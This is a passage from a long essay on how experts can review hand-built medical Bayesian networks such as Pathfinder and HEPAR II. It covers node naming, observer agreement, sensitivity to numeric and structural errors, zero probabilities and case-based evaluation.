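The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about what he called "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Jocelyn Paine's column of the same title (2009) explains these as names for what programmers would like a program to do rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's best-known example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes without evidence that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding (also quoted in the web note *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

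McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. Some programs of the time represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's suggestion to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, after which the supposed fact "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky adds that the HAPPINESS node is just an empty token with "a suggestive English name". Wentworth uses nearly the same phrase for the variables of a Bayesian network.

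Mitchell extends the warning to the names of benchmarks. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, but a program can outscore people on it without having that skill in general. The label "probability of pneumonia" on a diagnostic network's output can mislead people in the same way if the numbers behind it came from patients whose pneumonia nobody had confirmed.

Still, unlike HAPPINESS, a node in a diagnostic network has a table of probabilities, which a doctor can compare with the node's name. A doctor who does this for the bleeding node in HEPAR II will find that the labels and the probabilities do not fit together. The name and the numbers together amount to a medical claim that a hepatologist can recognise as false. Nobody could have noticed the error if random strings had replaced the words.

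A node's name can help reviewers find an error when the node's probabilities don't fit the name. The name doesn't help when the probabilities fit it but the people entering data use the word differently, as they might with "fever".

### How far the replies succeed

The simplest of several objections to Wentworth's post was about size. One commenter thought the point was true and important but the title too strong. The commenter argued that if a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter proposed a more modest title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another reader doubted that the probabilistic model would usually be much smaller,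 arguing that it can be small only if its builder understands the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, or if the data are too noisy to support anything more complicated.

For the medical networks, the count of numbers in a model is a poor guide to how easily an expert can review it. Pathfinder has 74,854 numbers in its tables, about 34 times as many as the 2,201 in a neural network of the size that Uchiyama and colleagues used for brain metastases. The two models do different jobs, but a pathologist would probably still rather review Pathfinder's tables than the 2,201 weights. Each of Pathfinder's numbers belongs to a named finding and a named disease, so the pathologist can go straight to the ones that matter for a puzzling case. This supports Wentworth's claim about how much depends on the names, but it also shows why builders are right to want them.

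Other readers pointed out that Wentworth had conflated following how the parts of a model produce its answer with checking what each part represents. A decision tree's steps are easy to follow because a reader can start at the top and see which branches apply to the patient, even if the box marked "fever" depends on a broken thermometer. Wentworth's argument is about what the parts represent, and does little to show that a neural network's steps are equally easy to follow.

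The disagreement is partly over what "interpretable" should mean. One reader imagined a hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. The reader considered this program interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth did not, because what the program labels "tree" does not reliably correspond to actual trees. The reader's definition is more useful for expert review, since the purpose of a review is to learn where a model will fail.

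But the green-pixel program differs from a diagnostic network in a way that favours Wentworth. Someone reading the program can compare the name "tree" with the rule for applying it. In a typical hand-built network, a finding such as "fever" is just a labelled space where somebody enters "yes" or "no". Any rule for choosing between them is in the builders' notes or the doctor's head.

Another objection is that a reviewer can ask the person who created a node what it means, but a learned node has no author to ask. The definition of "rare" that the Pathfinder pathologists settled on exists whether or not a later user reads it. Wentworth answered that large programs written by people have the same fault as neural networks. Their variables gradually stop matching their names, and many ordinary software bugs are of this kind. He accepted that the problem is much worse in a system generated by a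 learning program than in one of equal size written by people. A reader replied that this concession contradicts the title of the post, which seems right.

Wentworth argued that the comparison with hand-built models is unfair. People cannot write out everything that a large neural network learns, so a probabilistic model with the same abilities would also have to come mostly from data, and no person would have defined most of its nodes. This is a reasonable point about AI in general, but it does not apply to Pathfinder or the swine fever network, where people defined every variable. The version of HEPAR II with probabilities learned from patient records falls in between. Experts chose the names, but each probability reflects whatever the clinic's staff recorded under that heading.

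Another objection was that a Bayesian network's structure limits what the system can compute. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some enormous graph, they would regard this as great progress, even if they could not say what the nodes represented. Anyone who starts with a Bayesian network already knows that it does this kind of inference. Wentworth thought the argument decent and accepted part of it, but he noted that Bayesian networks and neural networks are both circuits in which each part connects to only some of the others. The main benefit of a Bayesian network for a reviewer is probably that a builder can correct one part without changing the rest, as Reiter emphasizes.

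The argument came up again in an August 2025 online discussion about whether any very capable AI must be inscrutable. Some participants compared AI to secure software. Engineers make software secure by restricting how they write it, because it is very hard to prove anything about an arbitrary program afterwards. Others replied that nobody could write down every fact about the world by hand, such as the usual colour of tyres, so a very capable AI has to learn most of what it knows. One hope had been that a learning program would at least store its concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. A reviewer would then know where to find each concept but not what it represented, like someone reading a Bayesian network whose nodes have random strings for names.

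Another post that links to Wentworth's, from May 2026, discusses compiling programs into neural networks and decompiling networks into programs. A program needs variable names to be readable. Researchers already use language models to suggest names in deliberately obscured code, and the same technique might work for decompiled networks. Someone would still have to check that each variable behaved as its new name implied.

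### Findings with written definitions

Medicine has a partial way of doing that check, which the sprinkler example leaves out. Many clinical findings have written definitions, so two people can apply the same definition to the same patient and researchers can count how often they agree. The usual measure is kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

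Suppose two doctors each report an irregular edge on 20% of breast lumps. By chance, they would agree on 68% of the lumps (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

*Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* (posted online in 2018, with references no later than 1972) describes an early project on abdominal pain in which a group of doctors compared the histories and examinations they had each recorded. They disagreed as badly as earlier researchers had predicted, but after they wrote agreed definitions, their disagreement fell quickly and considerably. When they used the definitions with a diagnostic computer system on 552 patients, faulty recording of findings could account for wrong diagnoses in at most 4.7% of cases, or about 26 patients.

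This is good evidence that a name can acquire a stable meaning, at least among people who helped to define it. Before the doctors agreed on definitions, they were presumably using ordinary medical words that any of them would have approved in a list of variables. A doctor at another hospital who saw only the words would be in much the same position as they were then. The result also concerns only the findings, so doctors can agree perfectly on whether a patient has a tender abdomen while the system has the wrong probability of tenderness in appendicitis. They can also agree and all be wrong, for instance if they share a poor technique for examining the abdomen.

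Written definitions do not always produce close agreement. Radiologists describe breast lumps on ultrasound with BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary from the American College of Radiology. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports kappas between observers of 0.66 for a lump's orientation, 0.45 for its shape and only 0.33 for its margin. If a network had a node for each of these features, the names would be equally clear, and a reader could not tell from them that radiologists agree less about "margin" than about "orientation".

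One observer's descriptions of the same lump can also change over time. Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues (2015), in *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had one person describe the same 264 lumps three times over three months. Between the first two readings, a month apart, kappa was 0.98 for echo pattern but 0.16 for the lump's boundary. For all the features together, kappa was 0.77 after one month and 0.56 after three. The researchers suspect that memory of the earlier reading inflated agreement at one month.

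They then gave each set of readings to a simple Bayesian program that estimated the probability of cancer. Its accuracy hardly changed. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign lump was between 77% and 82% for all three readings. But the program learned its probabilities afresh from each set, so it could adjust to how the observer was using the words at the time. A hand-built network keeps the probabilities the expert gave it, so the diagnosis may suffer if users apply "boundary" differently from the expert. To find out how much, researchers would have to train the program on one reading and test it on another. The study does show that the same name can refer to noticeably different observations with little change in the program's accuracy.

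A pathologist's reading of one finding can also depend on what else the pathologist has seen. Sheibani, Nathwani and colleagues (1988), in *Variability in interpretation of immunohistologic findings in lymphoproliferative disorders by hematopathologists*, asked eight specialists to interpret immune stains from 56 patients with lymph-cell disorders. The specialists had fewer major disagreements when they could see ordinary tissue sections as well as the stains. Looking at both is good practice, but if the sections influence how a pathologist reads the stain, a node named "stain positive" partly represents the appearance of the tissue. A network that has both findings and no arrow between them would then count some of the same evidence twice.

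In *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, Nathwani and colleagues (1997) had 19 pathologists diagnose slides from 30 patients, some with Pathfinder and some without. Pathfinder was significantly better than the pathologists at working out the diagnosis from a set of findings. Yet pathologists who used it agreed with the expert consensus on only 40% of the slides, compared with 32% for those who worked without it. Much of the remaining error probably arose when pathologists examined the slides and decided which values to enter. A reviewer could not have detected such errors by checking Pathfinder's node names and probability tables.

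The difficulty is greater when the users have no medical training. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had people enter 114 written cases, rather than their own symptoms, into a website that suggests possible conditions. Three testers who were free to choose each patient's main complaint all chose the same one, allowing for synonyms, in only 21 cases. Their agreement on the website's most likely condition, measured by kappa, was 0.49. Kappa rose to 0.72 with another three testers, who were given the main complaint and strict rules for answering further questions. The website's software changed between the two rounds, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with the strict rules, the share of correct answers ranged from 44% to 57% depending on the tester.

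All of these measurements concern things that somebody can observe and enter, but diagnostic networks also contain variables that nobody observes directly at the time. In the swine fever network, for example, a vet on a farm has to infer an infected upper airway from signs like snivelling. Two vets who agree that a pig is snivelling may still mean different things by "infected". Checking that node would take a laboratory test or a post-mortem on the same pigs, and a definition of "infected". Disease names also need careful definition, because one name can cover subtypes with different findings, as one did in Pathfinder.

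## Which errors in numbers and arrows change the diagnosis

A Bayesian network's tables may hold more numbers than a reviewer has time to check, as Pathfinder's do. Many of those numbers could be somewhat wrong without changing any diagnosis, but a mistake in a few of them could rule out the right disease. A program can often identify which numbers the reviewer should check first.

### How one number affects the answer

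Take one entry in one table, call it x, and leave the rest of the network alone, except that the other entries in its row adjust so that the row still adds up to 1. The probability of the patient's findings is a sum of products, and x appears at most once in each product. That probability is therefore a straight-line function of x. So is the probability that the patient has both the findings and the disease. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of the disease given the findings:

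P(disease | findings) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

This is the sensitivity function, whose constants a, b, c and d depend on the findings and on all the other entries. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, posted online in 2011) shows that a program can compute the effect of every entry in roughly the time it needs for a few ordinary diagnoses.

In the small fever network, let x be the probability of fever in a patient with neither flu nor pneumonia, which is 0.05. Then

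P(pneumonia | fever) = 0.0183 / (0.882x + 0.0976)

This is 0.129 when x is 0.05 and would be 0.098 if x were 0.10. The table shows how the 0.129 changes when each number in the network rises by 0.01.

| Number raised by 0.01 | Original value | New probability of pneumonia given fever |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.183 |
| Fever with neither disease | 0.05 | 0.121 |
| Rate of flu | 0.10 | 0.122 |
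| Fever with pneumonia only | 0.905 | 0.130 |
| Fever with flu only | 0.81 | 0.128 |
| Fever with both diseases | 0.981 | 0.129 |

A doctor with time to check only one number should check the 2% rate of pneumonia. The 0.981 matters less, because even changing it to 0.5 would lower the probability of pneumonia only to 0.123. But this ranking applies only when nothing is known about the patient except the fever. Once a test shows flu, the two rows without flu have no effect, and changing the 0.981 to 0.5 would halve the probability of pneumonia, from 0.024 to 0.012.

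The ranking should also reflect how far wrong each number could be. Coupé and colleagues give every estimate a plausible interval. In their made-up network for brain tumours, a patient with severe headaches has a 0.10 probability of a tumour. The chance that a tumour causes such headaches could plausibly be anything from 0.65 to 0.9, but varying it across that range only changes the patient's probability to between 0.09 and 0.12. The chance of a tumour in someone without metastatic cancer is much less certain, at 0 to 0.25, and varying it changes the patient's probability to between 0.05 and 0.30, so an expert's time would be better spent on that estimate.

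A program can also start with an answer that an expert thinks is wrong and find changes to the network's numbers that would correct it. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, there is smoke in a building but no report of people leaving. Their network gives a 0.25 probability of fire, and they think it should be at least 0.5. Their program, SamIam, listed five numbers and a change to each that would be enough on its own. Three of the changes were absurd, such as raising the chance that people leave when no alarm has sounded from 0.001 to 0.923. The two sensible changes were raising the rate of fires from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowering the chance of smoke without fire from 0.01 to 0.003.

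Chan and Darwiche think experts would struggle to find such numbers by looking through the tables. Once the program has found them, anyone who knows about fire alarms can reject the absurd ones, because each number is a claim about fires, alarms or people. But a change that corrects one answer may make others worse, so Chan and Darwiche advise using the list to decide where to look.

*Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2023) presents its package as the first comprehensive software for checking a Bayesian network and calls what other programs offered minimal.

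### Errors in many numbers at once

Checking one number at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* (2025) proposes varying many numbers together for this reason. This matters for hand-built networks because an expert who is generally overconfident will get many numbers wrong in the same direction.

*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports experiments on how precise the numbers need to be. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, posted online in 2013) summarises the experiments and suggests explanations for the results. The experiments used three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, all taken from a larger network called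 CPCS. The researchers had too few real patients, so they used the full network to generate artificial ones.

The researchers disturbed a probability by converting it to odds and multiplying or dividing the odds by a random factor, typically about 10 at the lowest setting and 1,000 at the highest. Even the lowest setting could easily turn 0.8 into 0.29 or 0.98. They made 270 noisy networks and ran 291,200 diagnoses on these and the originals. The average probability that the networks gave to the truth fell only modestly. Errors in how strongly a disease causes a finding did the most harm and made the networks miss diseases that were present. Errors in the background rates mostly caused false alarms. The researchers concluded that getting the variables and their relationships right is much more important than getting precise probabilities.

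That conclusion depends on scoring the networks by an average, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues point out that a system that always gives a probability of 0.7 gets the same average score as one that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. A doctor treating one of those patients would much rather have the first system. The test patients also came from CPCS itself, so its variables and arrows were correct for them by construction.

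Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on the version of HEPAR II whose probabilities came from patient records. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because the noise increased the low rates of all the diseases. But the order of the diseases changed for individual patients, so they counted how often the network ranked the correct disease first.

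By this measure, accuracy fell as noise increased, both in HEPAR II and in seven networks that a program had learned from other medical data. The only errors that did almost no harm were small ones, which typically multiplied or divided the odds by no more than about 1.6, enough to turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.86 or 0.72. *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* also criticises the use of average probabilities, and reports unexpected sensitivity in some networks for diagnosing aircraft faults.

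Oniśko and Druzdzel think the results conflict mainly because the studies used different measures. The networks also differed. Those from CPCS used noisy-OR throughout, while HEPAR II could use something similar for only about half its variables. The order of the diseases is more useful to a doctor choosing between diagnoses, so the HEPAR II result is probably the better guide to how much the numbers matter.

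The direction of the errors also mattered. Pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1, as an overconfident expert would, lowered accuracy very little, while pushing them towards the middle lowered it most. This is reassuring because experts tend to be overconfident. But experts sometimes write exactly 0, and the experiment did not test that error because its formula for adding noise could never turn a small probability into 0.

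### Zeros

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and one patient has three findings that are each 20 times more common in this disease than in its rivals. If the findings are independent given the disease, they raise the odds from 1:9 to about 889:1, a probability of 0.999. A fourth finding that is 100 times rarer in this disease than in its rivals cuts the odds to about 8.9:1, which is still a probability of 0.90. But if the expert entered zero as the probability of the fourth finding given the disease, the probability of the disease is 0, whatever else the doctor finds.

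It would be easy to read past the mistake. Suppose half of the patients with rival diseases have the fourth finding.

| Probability of the fourth finding in this disease | Probability that the patient has the disease |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 0.0005 | 0.47 |
| 0.00005 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 |

All four entries in the left-hand column amount to "almost never", and few specialists have seen enough patients to choose between them. Chan and Darwiche prove a rule that explains why the choice matters so much. Changing an entry for a yes/no variable cannot change the odds of the diagnosis by a larger factor than it changes the odds of that entry. Going from 0.005 to 0.0005 divides the entry's odds by ten, about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.09. If the entry goes to 0, the factor is infinite and the rule sets no limit. Small errors in numbers very close to 0 or 1 can therefore do the most damage,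 especially when the diagnosis is uncertain.

In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Oniśko and Druzdzel measured how much zero probabilities reduced the accuracy of HEPAR II. They rounded the network's 2,139 probabilities to increasingly coarse scales and counted how often it ranked the correct disease first. They then repeated the test after replacing every zero created by rounding with a small number, such as 0.001.

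| Rounded to the nearest | Correct, with zeros | Correct, with small numbers instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 1/10 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 1/5 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 1/2 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to the nearest tenth turned hundreds of them into zeros and halved the network's accuracy. When the zeros were replaced with a small number, the same rounding lowered accuracy by little more than one percentage point. It made little difference whether that number was 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. Even when every probability was either almost 0 or almost 1, the network still ranked the correct disease first for nearly half the patients.

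A reviewer of HEPAR II therefore gains little by arguing over whether a number should be 0.30 or 0.35. The study does not show that much larger disagreements, like those among the swine fever experts, are harmless.

Zeros also help to explain why small random errors made Pathfinder much less accurate. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 1990; posted online in 2013) tested the network on 60 "classic" cases with known diagnoses. The original network ranked the correct disease first in 59 cases, or 98.3%. Ng and Abramson then added random errors to all the probabilities of findings. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduced accuracy to 90.0%, and a standard deviation of 0.025 reduced it to 78.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that Nathwani had done his work well and that further refinement would not help much.

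In a follow-up study a year later, they said it had been a mistake to add errors to the zeros and ones, which made impossible findings possible. They had also treated all other probabilities alike, although an error of 0.005 hardly affects a probability of 0.5 but makes one of 0.001 six times as large. This time they left the zeros and ones alone and added the errors on a scale that makes smaller changes to probabilities near 0 or 1. Accuracy stayed above 95% until the errors became fairly large.

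The two studies use the same labels for noise settings of different sizes, so the fairest comparison is between settings that would typically move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525. At that level, accuracy was 78.0% in the first study and 96.3% in the second. Most of the accuracy lost in the first study must have come from noise in probabilities at or near 0 and 1.

The second study is reassuring only if Pathfinder's zero probabilities are right. Some of Nathwani's early zeros were wrong, and classic cases are unlikely to include the rare findings that would reveal any remaining wrong zeros.

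Ng and Abramson also noticed that simple diagnoses can be the most fragile. Pathfinder's diagnosis of hairy cell leukaemia depends entirely on hairy cells being present, so an error in the probability for that finding is enough to lose the diagnosis. When a diagnosis rests on many findings, the others can make up for one wrong probability.

They say outsiders could run these tests because Bayesian networks are transparent. Access to the numbers was probably enough, though, since researchers can also add noise to a neural network's weights. The named entries help later, when someone has to decide whether a number that strongly affects the diagnosis is correct.

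### Missing, extra and reversed arrows

Many builders believe that a network's structure matters more than its numbers. Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, tested this on eight networks of 10 to 35 variables that a program had learned from medical data. They treated each network as correct, then removed variables, removed arrows or reversed arrows step by step. After each change, the program re-estimated the probability tables from the same patients' data. They measured how well each network separated patients in its largest diagnostic group from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

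Most of the networks lost little accuracy with up to 10% of their variables missing, 20% of their arrows missing or 70% of their arrows reversed. Missing variables did the most harm, particularly those that carried the most information about the diagnosis. In a network for cardiotocography, which records a baby's heart rate before birth, removing the most informative 20% of variables lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40% lowered it to 0.64. In that network and two others, accuracy started to fall as soon as the researchers removed informative variables. Removing variables at random made much less difference.

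Removing about 10% of the arrows did less harm, with a minimal effect in seven of the eight networks, but the damage was clear once 30% to 40% were gone. Removing strong arrows, where the parent greatly changes the child's probabilities, did the most harm.

Reversing arrows clearly lowered accuracy in only one network, the one for breast cancer recurrence. With every arrow reversed, the table for recurrence needed 299,376 rows, which the program had to estimate from only 286 patients.

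Ten years earlier, the same researchers, Oniśko and Druzdzel, had reached the opposite conclusion about arrows. In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, they found that removing half the arrows typically lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. But they measured accuracy as the share of correct diagnoses, and 78% of the patients in the cardiotocography data were normal, so a network with no arrows can score 78% there by calling everyone normal. The later study's measure avoids this problem, so its results deserve more weight.

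Neither study tested extra arrows. In the earlier one, Oniśko and Druzdzel argued that extra arrows would do little harm because the program would learn from the data that they made no difference. That argument doesn't apply to a hand-built network, where each unnecessary parent adds rows that the expert must fill in. The expert will probably give slightly different answers for rows that should be identical, as Nathwani did in the early version of Pathfinder.

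Re-estimating the tables also hides much of the harm that a reversed arrow could do in a hand-built network. If the only variables are pneumonia and fever, the arrow can point either way as long as the numbers match its direction. An arrow from fever to pneumonia needs the probability of pneumonia given fever, which is 0.13. An expert used to thinking from disease to symptom might instead enter the probability of fever given pneumonia, 0.9, making the answer about seven times too high.

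If the network also includes flu, wrong arrows can produce a wrong probability even when the numbers are right. Suppose arrows run from fever to both diseases and no arrow joins the diseases. If the doctor already knows the patient has a fever, then learning that the patient has flu leaves the probability of pneumonia at 0.13, when it should fall to 0.024. The eight networks in the 2024 study could not have this problem because each had only one diagnosis variable, so two diseases could never be competing explanations for a symptom.

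Some methods have a program infer the arrows from answers about which variables are independent, instead of asking for the arrows directly. Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026) prove in *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* that if any of the answers may be wrong, no program can always identify the right Bayesian network.

### Where to start reading

An expert should probably look for missing variables first. In the 2024 study, losing an informative variable did more harm than any other structural error. A sensitivity analysis cannot help find a missing variable because it ranks only the numbers already in the network. Comparing diseases in pairs, as Nathwani did, can help find one.

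The arrows around the diseases are the next priority for review, especially those between findings that are both strong evidence for the same disease. Arrow directions need less attention, except where several diseases share a symptom or the probabilities seem to be reversed, for example stating the probability of the disease given the symptom instead of the symptom given the disease.

A program can then list every 0 and 1. In HEPAR II, 116 numbers are 0 when rounded to two decimal places. Its expert spent a minute and a half on each probability, so checking those 116 would take about three hours, compared with more than fifty for all 2,139. A small number is safer than a zero when the expert is in doubt. Impossible events, such as a womb infection in a boar, should stay at 0.

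The disease rates are also worth checking, because there are few of them and they differ between settings. When Ng and Abramson gave all 63 of Pathfinder's diseases the same rate, the network got 53 of the 60 cases right instead of 59.

The expert can then work down the sensitivity ranking, starting with numbers that have both a large effect and a wide plausible interval. In HEPAR II, errors in the tables for laboratory tests did somewhat more harm than errors in those for medical history or physical examination, so the laboratory tables are a reasonable place to begin. In most of the other networks that Oniśko and Druzdzel examined, errors in variables close to the diagnosis did more harm than errors in distant ones.

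A ranking covers only the combinations of findings that someone has entered. An entry that has no effect on a typical patient's diagnosis may decide an unusual patient's, so the reviewer needs to run the analysis on unusual patients too.

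## Finding errors by running cases and testing expectations

Running cases through a network can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed on paper, but only if the cases involve those mistakes. The builders of Pathfinder described in detail the mistakes they found in one such test.

### Rating Pathfinder's diagnoses

Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of the system. Pathfinder 1 treats all findings as independent given the disease, while Pathfinder 2 has arrows between findings. They took the test cases in sequence from a library of cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, and kept even badly stained or cut sections. Because they were referrals, the cases were probably at least as hard as those for which a pathologist would want a computer's help. Heckerman and Nathwani selected over 100 cases but had time for only 53.

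A community pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani examined the slides and entered what she saw. If she was unsure what to look for next, she could see both versions' suggestions. She could also consult a library of over 4,000 images if she was unsure about a finding.

For each case, Nathwani then saw her list of findings and the probabilities from both versions, in random order and without labels. He rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each set of probabilities reflected his own beliefs. The average was 7.99 for Pathfinder 1 and 8.94 for Pathfinder 2. If the versions were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

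Next, the builders looked for the cause in each case where the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 did better in 12 of these cases and worse in three.

| Cause of the difference | Cases where Pathfinder 2 was better | Cases where it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani judged a finding more accurately by considering another finding first | 5 | 0 |
| Partitions improved the probabilities | 4 | 0 |
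| The patient had findings that depend on each other | 3 | 0 |
| Nathwani had learned more since building Pathfinder 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The builders had split a disease into subtypes | 1 | 0 |
| The builders had left the tables inconsistent | 0 | 1 |
| Particular probabilities differed, for unknown reasons | 2 | 2 |

The middle column adds up to more than 12 because some cases had several causes.

The most common cause would have been hard to find by reading Pathfinder 1. Nathwani had to estimate for that version how often the large lymphoid cells in each disease have cytoplasm of a particular colour. The colour depends on the kind of large cell, so he had to average over the kinds in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he first estimated how often each kind of cell occurs in the disease, then how often each kind has each colour. The missing arrow in Pathfinder 1 had made his earlier figures worse, but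 they would have looked like ordinary estimates to anyone reading the table.

An earlier evaluation had exposed Nathwani's mistaken zeros for clusters of histiocytes, a type of immune cell. He would not have corrected these zeros by reading the tables, because the tables recorded exactly what he believed.

One case showed the benefit of splitting a disease into subtypes, as the builders had done with necrotizing lymphadenitis. The inconsistency was a row they had forgotten to fill in after a related probability stopped being zero. Their checks missed it, and it came to light only because Pathfinder 1, which has no such rows, gave the better answer in that case.

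In the four unexplained cases, the builders could identify which probabilities were responsible but could not explain why one version's were better. They did not look for causes in cases where the ratings were close, so they could easily have missed a mistake that both versions shared. The 53 cases also could not include all of Pathfinder's 63 diseases.

### What the errors would cost a patient

Heckerman and Nathwani estimated how much harm each version's errors would do, because a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale does not show whether Pathfinder 2 was worth the 40 or so extra hours it took to build.

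The builders measured harm in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis. For serious errors, he gave the risk of immediate, painless death that he would accept in exchange for being healthy again. For minor ones, he said what he would pay to avoid them, and the builders converted the money at $20 per micromort. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, for example, that harm counts as 5 micromorts. With about 60 diseases, there are some 3,600 pairs of true disease and diagnosis. Nathwani grouped diseases that have the same treatment and outlook, which reduced the number to 1,296, and the builders calculated the harm for most of those pairs from simpler judgements. This still took about 60 hours.

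Nathwani also looked at each list of findings and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. The builders treated these as correct. They worked out which diagnosis would do the least expected harm according to Nathwani's probabilities and which would do the least according to Pathfinder's, and then compared the two:

loss = expected harm of Pathfinder's choice − expected harm of Nathwani's choice

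Both terms use Nathwani's probabilities. Suppose he thinks a patient has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, and that the loss is 300,000 micromorts for missing Hodgkin's and 10,000 for treating it unnecessarily. The expected loss is then 30,000 micromorts for a diagnosis of mononucleosis and 9,000 for Hodgkin's, so Hodgkin's is the better choice even though it is less likely. If Pathfinder gave Hodgkin's a 1% chance, it would choose mononucleosis, which would increase the expected loss by 21,000 micromorts. A 20% chance would lead it to the same choice as Nathwani, so the expected loss would not increase even though Pathfinder's probability was twice his.

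In the test, Pathfinder 1 chose the same diagnosis as Nathwani in 47 of the 53 cases, and Pathfinder 2 in 50. The average loss per case was 340 micromorts for Pathfinder 1 and 16 for Pathfinder 2. Averaged over only the cases where the program's diagnosis differed from Nathwani's, the loss was about 3,000 micromorts for Pathfinder 1 and 280 for Pathfinder 2, so Pathfinder 2's errors were much less serious as well as fewer. At $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient, and the builders calculated that their extra work would pay for itself after three cases. The result is uncertain because there were so few disagreements, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

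Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that Pathfinder 2 is at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. The test supports this only weakly, because it counted every departure from his opinion as an error and so could not have shown Pathfinder outperforming him. It also could not detect a mistake that he and the system shared. While he still believed that histiocyte clusters never occur in most diseases, he would probably have given a high rating to a diagnosis that depended on that belief. Having other pathologists rate the same lists of findings would have shown whether the network reflected more than his own views.

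Comparing the diagnoses with the diseases that patients turned out to have would avoid the problem, but the builders had good reason not to. They had noticed that specialists often recognise a disease immediately and then report mostly findings that confirm it, which makes any version of the system look good. Non-specialists overlook or misread findings, and in a separate study a non-specialist's mistakes completely hid the difference between the two versions. So a test against true diagnoses can miss an error in the network because errors in the findings hide it.

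### Checking that more signs make a disease more likely

Experts can often say how a diagnosis should change even if they cannot say what its probability should be. The two vets who helped build the swine fever network made many such remarks, for example that bleeding in the skin always makes swine fever more likely. In *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008) turned remarks like these into a test.

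The property they tested is monotonicity, which means that adding a more severe finding never makes the disease less likely. Let e and e′ be two sets of findings for the same variables, where every finding in e′ is at least as severe as the matching one in e. A network is monotone if, for every such pair,

P(disease | e) ≤ P(disease | e′)

If the diagnosis has several levels, such as the stages of a cancer, the same must hold for the probability of being above any given stage.

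The researchers chose five signs: abnormal faeces, an unsteady gait, fever, general malaise and pinpoint bleeding in the skin. They assumed a suckling piglet that was otherwise normal. Each sign can be present or absent, so there are 32 combinations, and a program calculated the probability of swine fever virus in the blood for each. The probability is 0.001 with abnormal faeces and skin bleeding, for example, and rises to 0.017 when fever is added.

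The program then compared each combination with every combination that adds exactly one sign to it. Each of the five signs can be added to any of the 16 combinations of the other four, so there are 80 comparisons. The program did not need to compare combinations that differ by two or more signs, because if adding one sign never lowers the probability, adding several cannot lower it either.

In 76 of the comparisons, the probability did not fall. In the other four, it fell when abnormal faeces were added to the signs of a pig that already had an unsteady gait and malaise, with or without fever and skin bleeding. The largest fall was from 0.017 to 0.014.

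A fall in probability can be correct. In the small fever network, the probability of pneumonia should fall when a feverish patient turns out to have flu. Abnormal faeces could in principle have lowered the probability of swine fever in the same way, by pointing to an ordinary gut infection. So the researchers took the four pairs to two vets who had not helped to build the network. They presented each pair on cards that described two pigs in ordinary veterinary terms, without probabilities, and the vets said which pig was more likely to have swine fever.

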